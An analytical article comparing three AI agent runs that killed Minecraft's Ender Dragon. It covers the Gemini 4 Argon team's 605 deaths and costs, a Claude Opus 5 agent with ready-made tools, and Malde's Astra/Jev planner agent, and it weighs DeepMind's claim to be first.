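The agents spent about half the run fighting the dragon, which killed them 69 times. Between attempts, they used Mineflayer to read the dragon's internal state, including the number of its current behaviour phase. They also wrote rules for one another, such as never waiting on the platform where players arrive and approaching the dragon only when it has landed.

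Sometimes the dragon got stuck. Minecraft unloads the End when no players are there, so the agents could reset the dragon by leaving together. The quickest way back to their beds in the Overworld was to jump into the void and die. About 17 and a half hours into the run, all four did this within six minutes.

At least some of the team's 605 deaths were therefore deliberate. Infobae's *Gemini de Google logra terminar Minecraft después de 27 horas* (2026) attributes 351 of the 605 to ordinary monsters, 67 to drowning, 57 to the void and 47 to lava. On average, each character died about every 11 minutes. At that rate, a Hardcore run would have ended almost immediately, but here the team usually lost only time and any items the other characters couldn't recover.

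After about 21 hours, auratian pointed out that the ten crystals on the pillars kept healing the dragon to full health. It also worked out that a player could destroy them without a pickaxe by stacking dirt to climb up beside a pillar, punching the crystal and digging back down by hand. The team destroyed all ten over the next four hours and forty minutes, six of them by gyldenia. The dragon died 39 minutes later, when bulicame, with 2.5 of its own 20 health points left, landed the final blow.

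It's strange that the agents spent more than seven hours in the End before acting on the fact that the crystals heal the dragon. This is one of the best-known facts about the fight, and it must have appeared many times in Gemini 4 Argon's training data. The agents may have failed to connect it with what was happening, or they may have believed until then that they needed a pickaxe to get at the crystals.

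### Costs and limits of the Gemini run

By the time the dragon died, the four agents had written 2,783 programs totaling 63,313 lines of code, and 22% of the programs had ended in an error. The agents had made about 24,000 model calls, which took in 1.35 billion tokens and produced about 16 million. The calls cost about $520 at Google's introductory list prices, or $1,040 at the standard price. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* gives the cost as $810, but that includes the Observer and a day of activity after the win.

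Faldor and colleagues acknowledge limits to the test, including the exact knowledge of hidden blocks that Mineflayer provides and the gentler rules of Easy difficulty. The model also started with extensive knowledge of Minecraft and Mineflayer, so the run tested whether it could turn that knowledge into working programs, not whether it could learn an unfamiliar game.

The server also restarted six times, pausing the game for about 20 minutes in total. It saved every five minutes and returned to the latest save after a failure, so each restart could undo up to five minutes of play. That might have erased some of the team's progress or restored something it had just lost. The restarts can't explain much of a 27-hour run, though one could matter if it came soon after an important death.

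The researchers reported a single run. It was the first one they launched, so they didn't pick the best of several attempts. But a team that wins only 5% of the time could still win on its first try, so the result is weak evidence of how often these agents would succeed.

### Claude Opus 5 with 37 ready-made tools

The Claude Opus 5 agent finished much faster, and on Normal difficulty. The project's developer, AI Bengineering, gave a single agent 37 high-level tools for playing Minecraft. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* reports that the agent killed the dragon after 3 hours and 56 minutes, with 388 tool calls, one death and no human input after the prompt. The run cost about $93 at ordinary API rates and mostly used Opus 5 at high reasoning effort.

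If each character's time is counted separately, the Gemini team took about 28 times as long as the Opus agent. The tools probably explain most of this gap. The Opus agent made one call every 37 seconds on average, so the code behind the tools must have handled anything that needed a fast reaction. The Gemini agents had to write and debug that kind of code while monsters were attacking them.

The two runs also used different models, which could matter, and luck with the world can easily save or add hours, for example if a fortress is close to the portal. Faldor and colleagues mention a fixed seed for Malde's project but not for this one, so the Opus agent's world may have been random. Still, the Opus agent died only once on Normal, while the Gemini team died 605 times on Easy, which suggests that most of the Gemini team's deaths came from poor control of the characters rather than from the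 game being too hard for an AI agent.

### Astra as a planner

On September 20, five days after Vals posted about the potatoes, the engineer Ronak Malde announced an agent that had killed the Ender Dragon with Astra's help. The run took 8 minutes and 43 seconds and cost less than a dollar.

The agent combined two models. According to ASCII.jp's *AIがマイクラのラスボスを8分43秒で討伐 「考えるAstra」と「即断するJev」の分業が面白い*, Astra decided the next goal and where to go. Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI, received that goal along with the character's position, items and surroundings, and chose an action such as moving, digging, crafting or attacking. Mineflayer then carried out the action. Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* explains that Jev picks from a list of options and attaches a confidence figure to its choice. Jev can't write its own plans and doesn't read the screen.

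This arrangement gets around Astra's slowness. Malde's agent called Astra 35 times, or about once every 15 seconds, the same delay Astra described as a problem in its notes during Vals's run. But in Malde's agent, Astra planned in the background while Jev kept choosing actions, about one every four seconds, so the character didn't have to stand still and wait for a plan.

Astra also had much less to work out. Malde had already chosen the seed and the route, the agent used known coordinates, and Peaceful difficulty removed the danger from monsters and hunger. Much of the remaining skill was probably in the list of actions that Jev chose from. Another developer, Christian Mathiesen, had Jev play Pokémon Red, and a first version that could choose the buttons directly never left the starting town.

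#### How it reached the End without blaze rods

On Peaceful difficulty, the agent couldn't have collected blaze rods for Eyes of Ender. ASCII.jp reports that the agent started with an empty inventory and travelled through the Nether to the End, without explaining how it opened the End portal.

The most likely explanation is that Malde picked a world with one of the one-in-a-trillion portals that generate already full. Minecraft has 2⁶⁴ possible seeds, or about 18 quintillion, so there should be millions of such worlds. Faldor and colleagues say that Malde used a fixed speedrun seed, and a full portal is an obvious feature to look for when choosing one. The detour through the Nether also fits this explanation, because one block there corresponds to eight in the Overworld. That makes the Nether a good shortcut to a distant stronghold even for a player who can't collect blaze rods.

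Malde's software could instead have opened the portal with a command or briefly changed the difficulty. Playtech.ro's *Patru agenți AI au terminat Minecraft în 27 de ore* lists already active portals among the shortcuts in earlier community tests, but doesn't name the tests. Those portals could have come from lucky seeds, or somebody could have opened them in advance.

The agent killed the dragon with beds, which explode in the End as they do in the Nether. This method doesn't require a language model. Sportskeeda describes a Reddit user's bot that kills the dragon the same way and loses only one heart (two health points).

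| | Claude Opus 5 agent | Malde's agent | Gemini 4 Argon team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Who wrote the game-specific code | Mostly the developer, as 37 tools | Mostly the developer | The agents, on top of Mineflayer |
| Difficulty | Normal | Peaceful | Easy |
| World | Possibly random | Fixed seed, planned route | Random |
| Time to kill the dragon | 3 h 56 min | 8 min 43 s | 27 h 14 min |
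| Deaths | 1 | Not reported | 605 |
| Cost of the models | About $93 | About $0.97 | About $520 |

### Whether the Gemini team was first

Faldor and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, their run is "the first end-to-end autonomous completion of Minecraft by AI agents". They add in the same sentence that they used only the standard Mineflayer library, without a world scouted in advance or other game-specific tools written by humans. The claim is probably right if it covers only runs under those restrictions, but wrong if it covers all runs, because the Opus agent had finished the game without human input a month before the paper came out.

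The Opus agent and the Gemini agents all relied on human-written code for Minecraft, which for the Gemini agents included the pathfinding plugin. People had put more skill into the Opus agent's tools, and the Gemini agents did far more of the work themselves. DeepMind could object on these grounds that the Opus agent wasn't really autonomous. The difference is real, but it isn't a good reason to call only one of the runs autonomous.

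The other rivals are easier to rule out because Malde's agent followed a route chosen by a person, Neuro-sama had human teammates, and AltoClef follows hand-written rules.

Some of the press coverage left out these conditions. Infobae includes them when it describes the claim, but opens by saying that finishing Minecraft had until now seemed reserved for human players. Exame's *IA do Google morre 605 vezes antes de zerar Minecraft* (2026) is more careful and notes that the paper cites earlier dragon kills by AI. Like Vals's record, DeepMind's is impressive, but the claim is true only with its conditions.

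### Code compared with the screen

The Gemini run supports the view of Faldor and colleagues that playing from the screen is much harder. To find the stronghold, janesick used exact readings of a flying object. The rescue of the twelve eyes relied on exact coordinates, and the rules for fighting the dragon used internal data that never appears on the screen.

An agent that sees only the screen could replace some of this. Minecraft's debug screen shows the direction the player is facing, so the agent could point the crosshair at a flying eye and read off the angle. The dragon's health appears as a bar at the top of the screen. The code that keeps acting while the model thinks would probably be harder to replace.

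The screen-based runs by Vals and by Su and colleagues are consistent with this, since none of them reached the End. But Astra was also the planner in Malde's agent, which killed the dragon in under nine minutes. The controls don't fully explain that result, because Malde also removed the danger and supplied the route. A fair comparison would run the same model twice in the same world, once with Mineflayer and once with only the screen, a keyboard and a mouse.
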